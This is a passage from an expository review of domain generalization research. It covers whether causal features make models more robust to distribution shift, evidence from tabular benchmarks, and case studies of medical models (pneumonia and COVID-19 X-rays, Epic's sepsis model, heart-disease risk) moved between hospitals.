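| Sepsis within six hours | up to 47 hours in intensive care | more than 47 hours | 40 (5) | 6.4 |
| Correct answer at first attempt | about 700 schools | 10 other schools | 15 (9) | 13.2 |
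| High use of health care | public insurance | private insurance | 218 (20) | −4.0 |

Nastl and Hardt sorted the features by reading research on each outcome and consulting a medical practitioner. They called a feature "causal" only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and a reverse effect is hard to argue for. The wider "arguably causal" set adds features that plausibly affect the outcome, even if the outcome may also affect them. Features that are clearly effects of the outcome are "anti-causal". The rest have no obvious direct link to the outcome.

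For each selection, Nastl and Hardt trained tree-based models such as XGBoost, several kinds of neural network, and methods designed for shifts, including group-robust training and invariant risk minimization (IRM). Some of the methods designed for shifts need at least two source environments with enough data, which only eight tasks had. They ran 50 trials of each method with different settings and kept the one with the best accuracy on held-out source data. They trained about 42,000 models for the main results.

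Training and the choice of settings used no target data. However, the main comparison shows the best target accuracy that any method reached with each selection of features. A practitioner couldn't choose a method that way, although the same rule was applied to every selection.

### Diabetes and income

The diabetes task uses 1,444,176 responses to a US health survey. Nastl and Hardt sorted its 25 features as follows.

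| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Causal (4) | education, having smoked at least 100 cigarettes, sex, marital status |
| Added as arguably causal (13) | household income, body mass index (as a number and as a category), current smoking, fruit, vegetables, weekly alcohol, binge drinking, exercise, days of poor physical health, days of poor mental health, time since last checkup, missing a doctor's visit because of cost |
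| Anti-causal (6) | high blood pressure, high cholesterol, time since last cholesterol check, stroke, heart disease, health insurance |
| Other (2) | state, survey year |

Many of these choices are debatable. Obesity raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain, so body mass index is only arguably a cause. Insurance counts as an effect because the cost of treatment gives people with diabetes a reason to get insured.

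In the paper's plot for this task, all accuracies lie between about 87% and 88% in the source and between about 82% and 84% in the target, including the accuracy of always answering "no diabetes". Using all 25 features therefore improves on the constant answer by about one percentage point at most. Even the best models have a balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for people with and without diabetes, of only about 55%. A model could reach this figure by identifying 11% of the people with diabetes and 99% of those without it. Accuracy drops by four to five points from source to target, mostly because diabetes is more common in the target. This task is one of the 16, but it provides little evidence about which features carry over.

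The income task is more informative. The model predicts whether an employed adult earns more than $56,000, with New England as the target and the rest of the United States as the source. Accuracies in New England range from roughly 60% to 80%, depending on the features. The causal selection contains only age, sex, race and place of birth. Education, occupation and working hours are in the wider selection, because income can also affect them. A model that uses only the four causal features has no data on a person's job, so its lower accuracy is not surprising.

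### What held across the tasks

Nastl and Hardt report most of their results as counts. Here "matched" means that a selection was at least as accurate in both source and target, allowing for sampling error.

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All features matched or beat both causal selections | 16 of 16 |
| The wider causal selection matched or beat the strict one | 16 of 16 |
| The strict selection did little more than predict the more common outcome | 7 of 16 |
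| All features lost significantly less accuracy in the target than the strict selection | 7 of 16 |
| All features and the wider selection lost about the same | 15 of 16 |
| Adding effects of the outcome to its causes improved target accuracy | 5 of 5 |

Based on the counts, the causal features never had a clear advantage in accuracy. The paper's summary goes further and describes using all features as better "without exception", which is slightly too strong for tasks like diabetes, where the differences are tiny. The strict selection had a smaller drop than all features in only one task, predicting death in hospital, and that was because it predicted survival for practically everyone.

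Most surprisingly, the anti-causal features improved target accuracy when Nastl and Hardt added them to the causes. On their own, these features were no better than a constant answer in the source, and in two of the five tasks they did extremely badly in the target. A feature that is unreliable alone can thus be useful alongside others, as the symptoms were in the skin-cancer model.

Methods that automatically look for stable relations did not help either. IRM and four related methods never beat an ordinary model that used the arguably causal features on the eight tasks where they could run. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) found causes in only one of six tasks. FCI, the algorithm that I-SPEC uses, found causes in one of 14 tasks, and its simpler predecessor PC found them in four. For diabetes, both FCI and PC named high blood pressure as the only cause, although Nastl and Hardt consider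 it an effect.

ICP may have failed partly because the datasets are so large. Nastl and Hardt ran the search on the held-out income data, which contain 121,154 people. With that many people, a test can detect differences of less than one percentage point, so it may reject sets of features that are stable enough for any practical purpose.

### If the features were sorted wrongly

Since experts could disagree about how to classify many of the features, Nastl and Hardt checked whether misclassifying a single feature would change the result. They removed each causal feature in turn and added each remaining feature in turn to the arguably causal ones. Removing a feature never gave higher target accuracy than using all features, except in the task about students' answers. Adding one left target accuracy about the same or improved it.

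They also drew 500 random subsets of the features for each of 14 tasks and trained four of the strongest methods on them. Again, no subset was significantly better than all the features, apart from a few in the student task. A carefully chosen subset could still do better, and this test would probably miss it, because the 23 income features have more than eight million subsets and a random one usually drops many useful features along with any unstable ones.

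In the student task, every subset that did better left out the skill that a problem tests, such as rounding. This feature is almost certainly a cause of whether a student answers correctly. Nastl and Hardt found that the mix of skills differs greatly between the source and target schools, but they could not fully explain the result. The target schools may practice skills that are rare in the source schools, so that the model has learned little about how hard they are. Removing this feature helped, whereas advocates of causal features would expect it to hurt.

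### The 2025 reply

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that these results don't contradict causal theory because the theory's conditions were not met. They looked at Nastl and Hardt's plots of how much each feature's relation to the outcome changes between source and target, a change often called concept shift.

Machlanski and colleagues chose the three tasks with the largest gap in accuracy between the causal features and all features. In the income task, place of birth and race shifted a lot despite being on the causal list. The second task was to predict who has public health insurance, with people divided by disability. There, the relation shifted for age and for difficulties with vision and thinking. The third task was voting. Across these tasks, many of the features that were not on either causal list shifted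 little or not at all. They conclude that a model with all features did well because it could use these stable features that are not causes.

In their view, a shift in a supposed cause means that Nastl and Hardt misclassified it or that an unrecorded variable affects both it and the outcome. But the plots treat one feature at a time, so a genuine cause can also seem unstable because another cause shifts, as X₁ did in the skin-cancer model without X₂.

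Place of birth may be an example. Most people born in Texas in the source data probably still live in or near Texas, while those in New England have moved across the country, perhaps often for a job or a degree. Being born in Texas could then go with a higher income in New England than elsewhere, even if education and occupation affected income in the same way everywhere.

The reply includes a small simulation, in which

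$$y = a\,x + s\,\mathbf{b}^{\top}\mathbf{r} + \text{noise}.$$

Here x is the causal feature, **r** is a list of features that Machlanski and colleagues call non-causal, and s controls how those features relate to the outcome. They fitted two linear regressions on training data with s = 1, one using only x and the other using all the features. The model with all the features did better on target data with s = 1, but the model with only x did better on target data with s = −1.

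We can work out what happens in between. Assume that x and **r** are independent with mean zero, that the noise has variance 1, and that **r** contributes a variance of B to the outcome in the source. The target errors are then

$$1 + s^2 B \ \text{ with only } x, \qquad 1 + (1-s)^2 B \ \text{ with all features.}$$

For B = 1, this gives the following errors.

| s in the target | Only x | All features |
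|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.56 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| −1 | 2.00 | 5.00 |

The two models are equally good at s = 0.5, whatever the value of B. Dropping these features helps only if the unstable relation loses more than half of its strength.

Neither the simulation nor the experiments with digits and birds show that real populations contain such reversals. Calling the features in **r** "non-causal" is also questionable, because if the equation describes how y arises, they are direct causes of y whose effects change.

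The reply successfully defends the theory, but Nastl and Hardt had already written that their findings do not contradict it. They objected that the theory's assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like these, and the reply supports that objection. If experts who consulted the research still listed causes whose relations to the outcome are unstable, other modelers probably will too.

Machlanski and colleagues also criticize the original study for not checking that the causal features were stable before using them. But the plots that reveal the instability compare source and target data, so a modeler without target data cannot draw them. A modeler could compare several sources instead, as ICP does, but ICP had little success here. The reply therefore does not change the practical conclusion for these datasets, which is that a modeler choosing between the listed causes and all the features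 would have done better with all the features.

It is less clear how far that conclusion extends. The first version of the study was titled *Predictors from causal features do not generalize better to new domains* (2024), and its advice to practitioners in general was to train the best possible model on all available features. In the final version, the title is a question and the advice is limited to "these datasets".

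### DomainBed and the choice between models

Doubts about special methods began before this dispute. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, noticed that the many methods published for unseen environments had been tested on different data, with different networks and different ways of choosing settings. They built a common testbed, DomainBed, with seven image datasets and nine methods, including ordinary training, IRM and group-robust training. In each test, one environment was the target and the others were sources. They tried 20 random choices of settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in all.

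The table compares the average target accuracy of their ordinary training with the best result they found in earlier papers.

| Dataset | Environments | Best earlier result | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | six angles of rotation | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| PACS | photographs, art, cartoons, sketches | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| VLCS | four photograph collections | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Office-Home | four styles of picture | 65.5% | 67.5% |

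These figures alone do not prove that the special methods were useless. On PACS and VLCS, most earlier researchers had used a smaller network, ResNet-18, while Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used ResNet-50 and varied the training images by cropping, flipping and recoloring them. The comparison inside DomainBed is fairer because all the methods had the same networks and the same number of trials. There too, carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as the best special method.

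Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attributed much of the earlier confusion to how researchers chose between models. A method such as IRM has a penalty whose weight someone must set, and the best weight depends on a target that nobody has seen. They compared three ways to choose:

- by accuracy on held-out data pooled from all the sources;
- by leaving out one source at a time, training on the others and testing on the one left out;
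- by accuracy on data from the target itself, which they call an oracle and do not accept as a valid test.

A hypothetical version of the colored digits shows how much can depend on this. Suppose the color matches the label in 90% of images in one source, 80% in another and 10% in the target, while a model based on shape is right 75% of the time in all three. Suppose also that a method's trials have produced one model that uses color and one that uses shape.

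| Way of choosing | Score of color model | Score of shape model | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled source data | 85% | 75% | color |
| Leaving out one source | 85% | 75% | color |
| Oracle | 10% | 75% | shape |

The method found the right model, but both legitimate ways of choosing settings reject it. With the oracle, the method appears to solve the problem. Readers can't tell which outcome a paper reports unless they know how the settings were chosen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore recommend treating a method as incomplete until its designers specify how to choose the settings.

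The same difficulty affects the IRM results of Nastl and Hardt. They tried penalty weights between 0.1 and 100,000 and kept the model with the best source accuracy. This selection rule favors weak penalties whenever an unstable relation improves accuracy in the source. IRM might have done better with settings tuned on the target, but a modeler without target data could not have found them.

DomainBed is also limited because, as its paper notes, the environments in six of its seven datasets differ in how the pictures look but probably not in which label is right for a given picture. For example, a sketch and a photograph of a dog are both labeled "dog". The colored digits are the only dataset in which the relation between image and label changes between environments. The results are therefore better evidence about changes in style than about misleading correlations.

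### Later benchmarks

Newer comparisons have mostly repeated the finding. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) collects published scores on WILDS, a benchmark of real datasets with natural shifts, and concludes that most specialized methods, including IRM, perform about as well as ordinary training. It also reports that its own causally motivated method outperforms ordinary training on almost all the datasets. Earlier papers often made similar claims for their own methods, so independent tests would be more convincing.

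In *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion about the standard methods but make an exception for ensembles, which they describe as having a large advantage over ordinary training. An ensemble combines the predictions of several trained copies of a model, or averages the weights of one network at different stages of training.

Vuong and colleagues' explanation starts from two conditions that any model must meet to work in every environment. It must be the best possible model in each source, and its representation must keep all the information in the features about the underlying causal factor, such as an animal's shape. The second condition is easy to violate, because a penalty that makes representations similar across sources can also remove some of the information about shape, and no later step can restore it. They argue that ensembles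 tend to preserve this information.

The usual methods instead try to meet conditions that would guarantee success, such as a representation free of every unstable factor. Vuong and colleagues point out that nobody can verify these conditions with only a few sources. Their theory assumes that each source provides unlimited data and that the sources together cover every value of the causal factor, so it is better at explaining why a method may fail than at predicting when one will.

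*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* found that models that were more accurate in the source also tended to be more accurate in the target. Methods designed for robustness could reduce the drop in accuracy from source to target, but they also lowered source accuracy. The drop was strongly related to how much the frequency of the outcome changed. Removing unstable features does not address that change, as the diabetes task illustrates.

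*When Shift Happens* (2025) examines whether ordinary training does well on tabular data because most of the features are causes of the outcome. It uses simulated data with 50 features and varies the proportion that are causes from none to all. Ordinary methods again came closer to the best target accuracy than the special ones. Real tabular data show the same pattern, but if ordinary training also does better when many features are effects, the prevalence of causes cannot fully explain its success.

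Measurements of the shifts are harder to interpret. Nastl and Hardt calculated a concept-shift score for every task. It was 0.01 for lead in children's blood, 0.04 for high blood pressure, 0.10 for diabetes and 1.40 for income, but about 13 million for unemployment and more than 40 billion for the two tasks with 7,491 features. These scores vary too widely to compare the practical importance of shifts across tasks. They are most useful for comparing features within a task, as the 2025 reply does. Nastl and Hardt calculated them only after sorting the features and running the experiments, so the scores did not influence the sorting.

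A model with all features also needs every feature to be available in the target, a practical weakness that none of these comparisons measures. For example, a hospital that wanted to use the mortality model with 7,491 features would need to have all of them. *TabFSBench* (2025) is a benchmark for cases where features disappear or new ones are added between training and use.

### Mild shifts

As in the skin-cancer example, unstable features can be worth using when shifts are small. Nastl and Hardt confirmed this in simulations where they shifted the outcome, the features or the hidden common causes by increasing amounts. Using all features was best except when a strong shift affected only the features caused by the outcome. In that case, using only the causes of the outcome worked better.

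The shifts in these tasks are probably mild, because many of them divide a single survey or database by an attribute such as race, citizenship or insurance. Both groups answered the same questions, and the same institutions recorded their answers. A hospital with a different scanner or admission policy can differ from the source in ways that such a division cannot reproduce. Nastl and Hardt themselves name two medical problems where causal methods may be more useful: the pneumonia case and a change in a hospital's record system.

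They also offer a theoretical reason why ordinary training may be enough. If the environments contain the same kinds of cases and differ only in how common each kind is, the most accurate classifier in one environment is also the most accurate in the others. Strictly, this requires that the differences depend only on the features. Suppose 60% of patients with certain features are sick in the source, so the best prediction for them is "sick". If sick patients are half as common relative to healthy ones in the target, the share falls to 43% and the best prediction becomes "healthy". When the features almost determine the outcome, few patients have a probability of being sick this close to 50%, so the argument holds approximately.

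### Stable non-causes

Nastl and Hardt also removed the features outside the causal selections one at a time. In the income task, target accuracy fell significantly when they removed marital status, insurance through an employer, or the survey year. Insurance through an employer indicates what kind of job a person has, although it does not raise their income. It apparently indicates this in New England much as it does elsewhere. In the voting task, opinions on abortion and gun control helped in the same way, perhaps because they identify groups that vote similarly across regions.

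The stable-blanket recipe can keep such features even though they are not causes. Nastl and Hardt tested a simpler rule, which keeps only the causes. To test the recipe, someone would have to mark in advance which mechanisms differ between, say, New England and the rest of the country, and then compare the resulting selection with all the features. Neither their study nor the reply did this.

### Unmeasured causes

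The guarantee for causal features requires that the dataset contain all the direct causes of the outcome. The 25 features in the diabetes task don't include the respondent's age, even though diabetes becomes more common with age. If the age distribution differs between racial groups, the relation between diabetes and education can differ too, because older people tend to have spent fewer years in school. High blood pressure and heart disease also become more common with age, so these supposedly inferior features can partly make up for the missing cause.

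The effect of a cause can also vary from place to place because of circumstances that nobody recorded. Nastl and Hardt cite research in which smaller classes improved learning in Tennessee but did much less in California. A model trained in one state would be wrong in the other, even though class size is a cause in both.

Measurement error has a similar effect. Suppose an outcome is the sum of its only cause and noise, each with variance 1, and a survey records the cause with an error of variance 1. The best prediction in the source is half the recorded value, with a mean squared error of 1.50. If the variance of the cause is 4 in the target, the best prediction there is four fifths of the recorded value, with a mean squared error of 1.80. The source model's mean squared error in the target is 2.25, even though the survey and the way the cause produces the outcome are the same in both places.

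Measurement error in the causes also makes non-causes more useful, and *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) shows that a model then gives them weight. The paper tests the reverse on text by substituting noise for words that people had not marked as reasons for the label. In one test, this lowered source accuracy by about 10% and raised target accuracy by 1.5%. In another, it lowered source accuracy by 6.2% and target accuracy by 2.3% to 5.5%.

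## Observations of medical models moved between hospitals

Moving a model to another hospital can change the scanners, treatment habits and record-keeping as well as the patients. Predicting which relationships will fail is therefore a harder test for people when a model moves between hospitals than when a single survey is divided.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They kept X-rays from a third system, at Indiana University, for testing. The three collections held 158,323 images in total. Pneumonia appeared on 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai, 1.2% from NIH and 1.0% from Indiana.

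The table shows each network's AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Mount Sinai | Both mixed | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at NIH and Mount Sinai each performed worse at the other hospital than at their own. Neither performed significantly worse in Indiana than at its own hospital, but Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, too few to reliably detect a moderate drop in performance.

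The network trained on both collections seems excellent on the mixed test set but scored much lower on each half of that set. AUC is computed over pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, and at the reported frequencies, about 73% of the pairs in the mixed set consist of a sick patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gets all those pairs right without using any information about the lungs, and Zech and colleagues found that it has an AUC of 0.861. The network's scores imply that it ranked about 98% of the pairs from different hospitals correctly, almost exactly the same share as this rule.

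With its threshold set to catch about 95% of pneumonia cases, the network wrongly flagged 29% of the healthy patients in the mixed set and 77% of those in Indiana.

Zech and colleagues tested the explanation by building five training sets. Every set had 10,000 patients from each hospital, and 5% of all its patients had pneumonia. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

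| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, both mixed | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network scored better on its source hospitals when they were more unequal, but this improvement did not carry over to Indiana. It is less certain whether imbalance also made the network worse in Indiana, because the 95% intervals there overlap (0.55 to 0.73 in the first row and 0.65 to 0.82 in the balanced one).

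Zech and colleagues then trained a network to identify the hospital from the image. It was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images and 96% of those from Indiana. Metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left or right were one strong clue, but erasing them would not have hidden which hospital an image came from. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

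A model that stays in one hospital can have the same problem. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether each portable X-ray was taken on the wards or in the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers noticed only later, when they looked through the images by hand, that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the archive stored the emergency images with inverted colors.

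A modeler could have named "hospital" as a nuisance in advance, since the label was in the data and the difference in pneumonia rates was easy to calculate. The inverted colors were much harder to foresee. Zech and colleagues had no preset analysis plan and added the sorting rule only after outside review.

### COVID-19 and the origin of the images

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a dataset by combining 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 negative images from NIH. Any systematic difference between the two collections therefore matched the diagnosis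 perfectly, so no weighting could balance the data.

Networks trained on this dataset lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, confirming the suspicion about its mixed sources. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did well on held-out images from their own dataset and poorly on the other one. DeGrave and colleagues had expected the Spanish data to be safer for training, because its positive and negative images came from the same region and the same research team had published them.

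DeGrave and colleagues next looked for the cause:

1. They tested simpler models, which had the same gap between source and target. The gap also remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on it, so a difference in how the datasets defined a case did not explain it.
2. They made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they frequently highlighted left-right markers. Other highlighted areas included arrows, image edges and the diaphragm.
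3. They trained other networks to make negative images look positive and the reverse. These networks changed the lungs, and they also added or removed markers and altered the borders.
4. They edited images by hand and measured the effect on the prediction.

The edits provide the most direct evidence. The researchers swapped the left-right markers between one positive and one negative X-ray. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Shoulder height also affected the prediction, though few people would have listed it as a nuisance before seeing the maps. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of another negative image raised the log odds by 6.57.

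A model can also do well at a new hospital without relying on signs of disease. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets. If sex is related to COVID-19 in the same way at both places, a network can use sex to predict the disease without losing accuracy when it is moved. Some of the accuracy that remained after transfer may therefore not have come from signs of disease in the lungs.

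Zech and colleagues describe a more dangerous case, in which a network learns to detect the chest tube used to treat a collapsed lung. This can happen because the tube appears on such X-rays in many hospitals. The network may then miss new patients in the emergency department, who don't have a tube yet. The correlation between the tube and a collapsed lung changes between treated and untreated patients, so comparing hospitals can't reveal the problem if they all contribute images of treated patients.

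Both X-ray studies are old, and their accuracy figures should not be read as estimates for current systems. But newer designs still have the underlying problem. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) notes that the problem is not limited to COVID-19 or to certain types of model, and that more data do not necessarily help. The pipeline checks and standardizes X-ray collections before anyone trains a model on them.

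*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) tests datasets for one named property at a time. If a network that detects only that property can separate the positive images from the negative ones, the dataset contains a shortcut. The method found shortcuts through sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, and none in three collections curated by medical professionals. This is encouraging for expert curation, but it rules out only shortcuts through the properties tested, not through others such as the height of a patient's shoulders.

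### Sepsis and the habits of doctors

In health records, the nuisance variable is often what doctors do. Hospitals use prediction models to warn staff about patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released such a model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

One of the model's inputs was whether a patient had received antibiotics. Doctors often give antibiotics because they suspect an infection, so the input partly reflects their suspicion. Hospitals differ in how early doctors prescribe antibiotics and to whom. In a selection diagram, antibiotics would get a mark for the same reason as intensive care in the pneumonia graph. The input also makes the model's warnings less useful, because a doctor who has started treatment needs them less.

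*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that this first version's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 in tests by outside researchers. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) give the use of antibiotics and outcome labels that did not follow clinical criteria as possible reasons. They don't separate these explanations experimentally. A clinician could have drawn the arrow from suspicion of sepsis to antibiotics before the release, but antibiotic use became a prominent explanation only after hospitals had used the model.

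Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed the earlier concerns and let hospitals tune the model on their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used it, while more than 100 organizations still used the original. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems between 2023 and 2025. They excluded predictions made after a patient had met the criteria for sepsis. The table shows the results for the second version.

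| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC before onset of sepsis | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before clinicians' first sign of suspicion | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged visits that led to sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |

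The first version's AUC was between 0.65 and 0.84, and the second version did better at every site. It also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. This suggests its predictions did not just reflect the doctors' suspicions.

The scores ranked patients well, but hospitals needed different thresholds. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory, so using Emory's threshold in Michigan would have missed many more patients. False alarms were also common. To predict cases within the next 12 hours, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each true case.

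All four sites had tuned the second version on their own historical data, so these results do not show how a fixed model performs when moved between hospitals. Wong and colleagues say they cannot judge the untuned model. The comparison supports combining local tuning with a better model, but it does not show how much each contributed or whether a different choice of inputs would have been enough by itself.

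The recorded outcome also depends on clinical practice. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had taken a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics, in addition to signs of organ failure, so a patient whom nobody tested or treated could not count as a case. An alert could make its own prediction correct by prompting a doctor to order a culture. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new version was introduced, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

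### Heart-disease models that carried over

*Unlocking AI outside the training distribution* (Puli, 2024), a New York University (NYU) thesis by one of the designers of NURD, describes a more successful transfer. Puli and colleagues at NYU and Columbia University built models that predict when a patient will develop coronary heart disease. Each university's hospital system provided records from more than a million patients.

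The models, called DeepCat, could use 669 diagnoses, thousands of drug codes, 49 laboratory measurements, five vital signs, smoking and demographic information. The researchers chose features mainly because they occurred in both systems' records and were common enough in at least one of them, not because they were thought to cause heart disease.

The table gives each model's concordance, the share of comparable pairs of patients for which it correctly predicts who develops the disease first. The broad outcome includes angina, heart attacks and coronary insufficiency, while the narrow one includes only heart attacks. The first three rows are established risk scores.

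| Model | Broad, Columbia | Broad, NYU | Narrow, Columbia | Narrow, NYU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framingham | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Pooled Cohort Equations | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| PREVENT | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| DeepCat trained at NYU | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| DeepCat trained at Columbia | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

After transfer, each DeepCat model still had a concordance 0.03 to 0.06 higher than PREVENT, the best of the established scores. This agrees with the results on survey data, where models with all the features usually did best. But DeepCat was also more flexible and was trained on patients from the same city as the target, so the broad records may not explain the whole advantage.

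Adding diagnoses raised concordance by a median of 0.06 both at the original hospital and after transfer, whereas adding laboratory values and vital signs lowered most models' concordance after transfer. One might have expected the opposite, because these measurements have standard units, while hospitals differ in how they use diagnosis codes. Two explanations are possible, though both came after the result. Puli suggests that the hospitals differed in which patients they tested, so the pattern of missing measurements had a different meaning in each. A diagnosis may also summarize a long history, while one cholesterol test reflects a single day.

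The researchers chose the final sets of features for their performance at the other hospital, so the headline figures depended on labeled target data. When they chose the NYU model for the broad outcome by its performance at NYU, its concordance at Columbia was 0.782 rather than 0.809, still above PREVENT's 0.75. The model that transferred best had a concordance at NYU only 0.003 below that of the model that performed best there, but a modeler without target data could not have identified it.

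Both hospital systems are in New York City, where they may share patients and habits of care, and the researchers had converted both sets of records to a common format. Puli acknowledges that the hospitals' proximity may make the transfer look easier than it would be elsewhere. Doctors may also have given preventive drugs to patients who were high-risk by an older score, and a model trained on their records could wrongly rate such patients as low-risk. If both hospitals treated these patients the same way, testing the model at the second hospital would not reveal the error.

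### Several changes at once

None of these studies isolates a single nuisance the way the mixed X-ray experiment tried to. In the study by Zech and colleagues, most Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which hospitals use for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The labels also differed, because the labeling program at Mount Sinai counted an X-ray as positive even if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. A network moved from Mount Sinai was therefore tested on images from different equipment and healthier patients, with a stricter definition of the outcome, all at once.

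The sepsis results are also ambiguous. The model did better at Emory and MetroHealth, where more cases began in the emergency department. Wong and colleagues think that such cases are easier to predict than sepsis that develops during a long hospital stay. The lower AUC in Michigan may therefore reflect cases that are harder to predict rather than a change in what a given measurement means. The four systems also differed in how quickly they completed a blood count that the model needs in the first hour. The researchers had to exclude 30.1% of Michigan's sepsis cases, but only 9.8% of Emory's, because they lacked this count. *Transforming sepsis management* (2025) lists patients, practices and data quality together as obstacles to moving such models.

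These cases are also not a random sample of transfers. Failures are probably overrepresented, because a paper on the failure of a widely used model gets more notice than one on an uneventful success. Developers have the opposite incentive, to report successes. Wong and colleagues got Epic's own figures for its second sepsis model, an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, through a video meeting. The studies can show that particular transfers failed or succeeded, but not how often transferred models fail.

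### Splitting a drop in performance

Puli proposes the T-gap as a way to separate a badly transferred model from a target where prediction is hard for any model. Let A be the model trained at the source and B a model trained at the target with the same inputs. The usual drop in performance splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{A_{\text{source}} - A_{\text{target}}}_{\text{drop}} \;=\; \underbrace{B_{\text{target}} - A_{\text{target}}}_{\text{T-gap}} \;+\; \underbrace{A_{\text{source}} - B_{\text{target}}}_{\text{difference in difficulty}}.$$

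Each subscript indicates where the researchers tested the model. In one of Puli's examples, a heart-disease model's concordance was 0.11 lower at the other hospital, but the T-gap was only 0.02. The remaining 0.09 drop would have occurred even with a locally trained model.

The same calculation works for earlier results. The heart-disease rows use the narrow outcome, and their T-gaps are approximate because the two hospitals' final models used different features.

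| Model and move | At source | At target | Local model | Drop | T-gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, NYU to Columbia | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Heart disease, Columbia to NYU | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Pneumonia, NIH to Mount Sinai | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.802 | 0.055 | 0.107 |
| Pneumonia, Mount Sinai to NIH | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.750 | 0.085 | 0.033 |

The heart-disease model from NYU seems to have lost no performance at Columbia, but a model trained at Columbia did better. Of the two pneumonia networks, the one from Mount Sinai had the larger drop in performance and the one from NIH had the larger T-gap, so anyone comparing only the drops would have wrongly judged the Mount Sinai transfer worse.

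Puli used the same measure to compare groups of patients. Concordance after transfer differed by as much as 0.20 between groups defined by characteristics such as race and sex. These differences were more closely related to the local model's performance than to the T-gap, so replacing the transferred model with a local one would have left most of the inequality in place.

The T-gap depends on the quality of the local model. NIH had few pneumonia cases, so its local network may have been weak, which would make the T-gap too small. A local network can also score well by recognizing which department took an X-ray, which widens the T-gap even though lacking that shortcut is not a fault in the transferred model. Training a local model takes many labeled cases from the target.

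Another method reweights the source results to match the target's mix of patients. Suppose a model is right for 90% of emergency patients and 70% of ward patients. At the source, 80% of patients are in the emergency department, so overall accuracy is 86%. At the target, 40% are, so accuracy would be 78% if the model were as accurate within each group as it was at the source. If the observed accuracy is 73%, the mix of departments accounts for eight of the 13 points lost.

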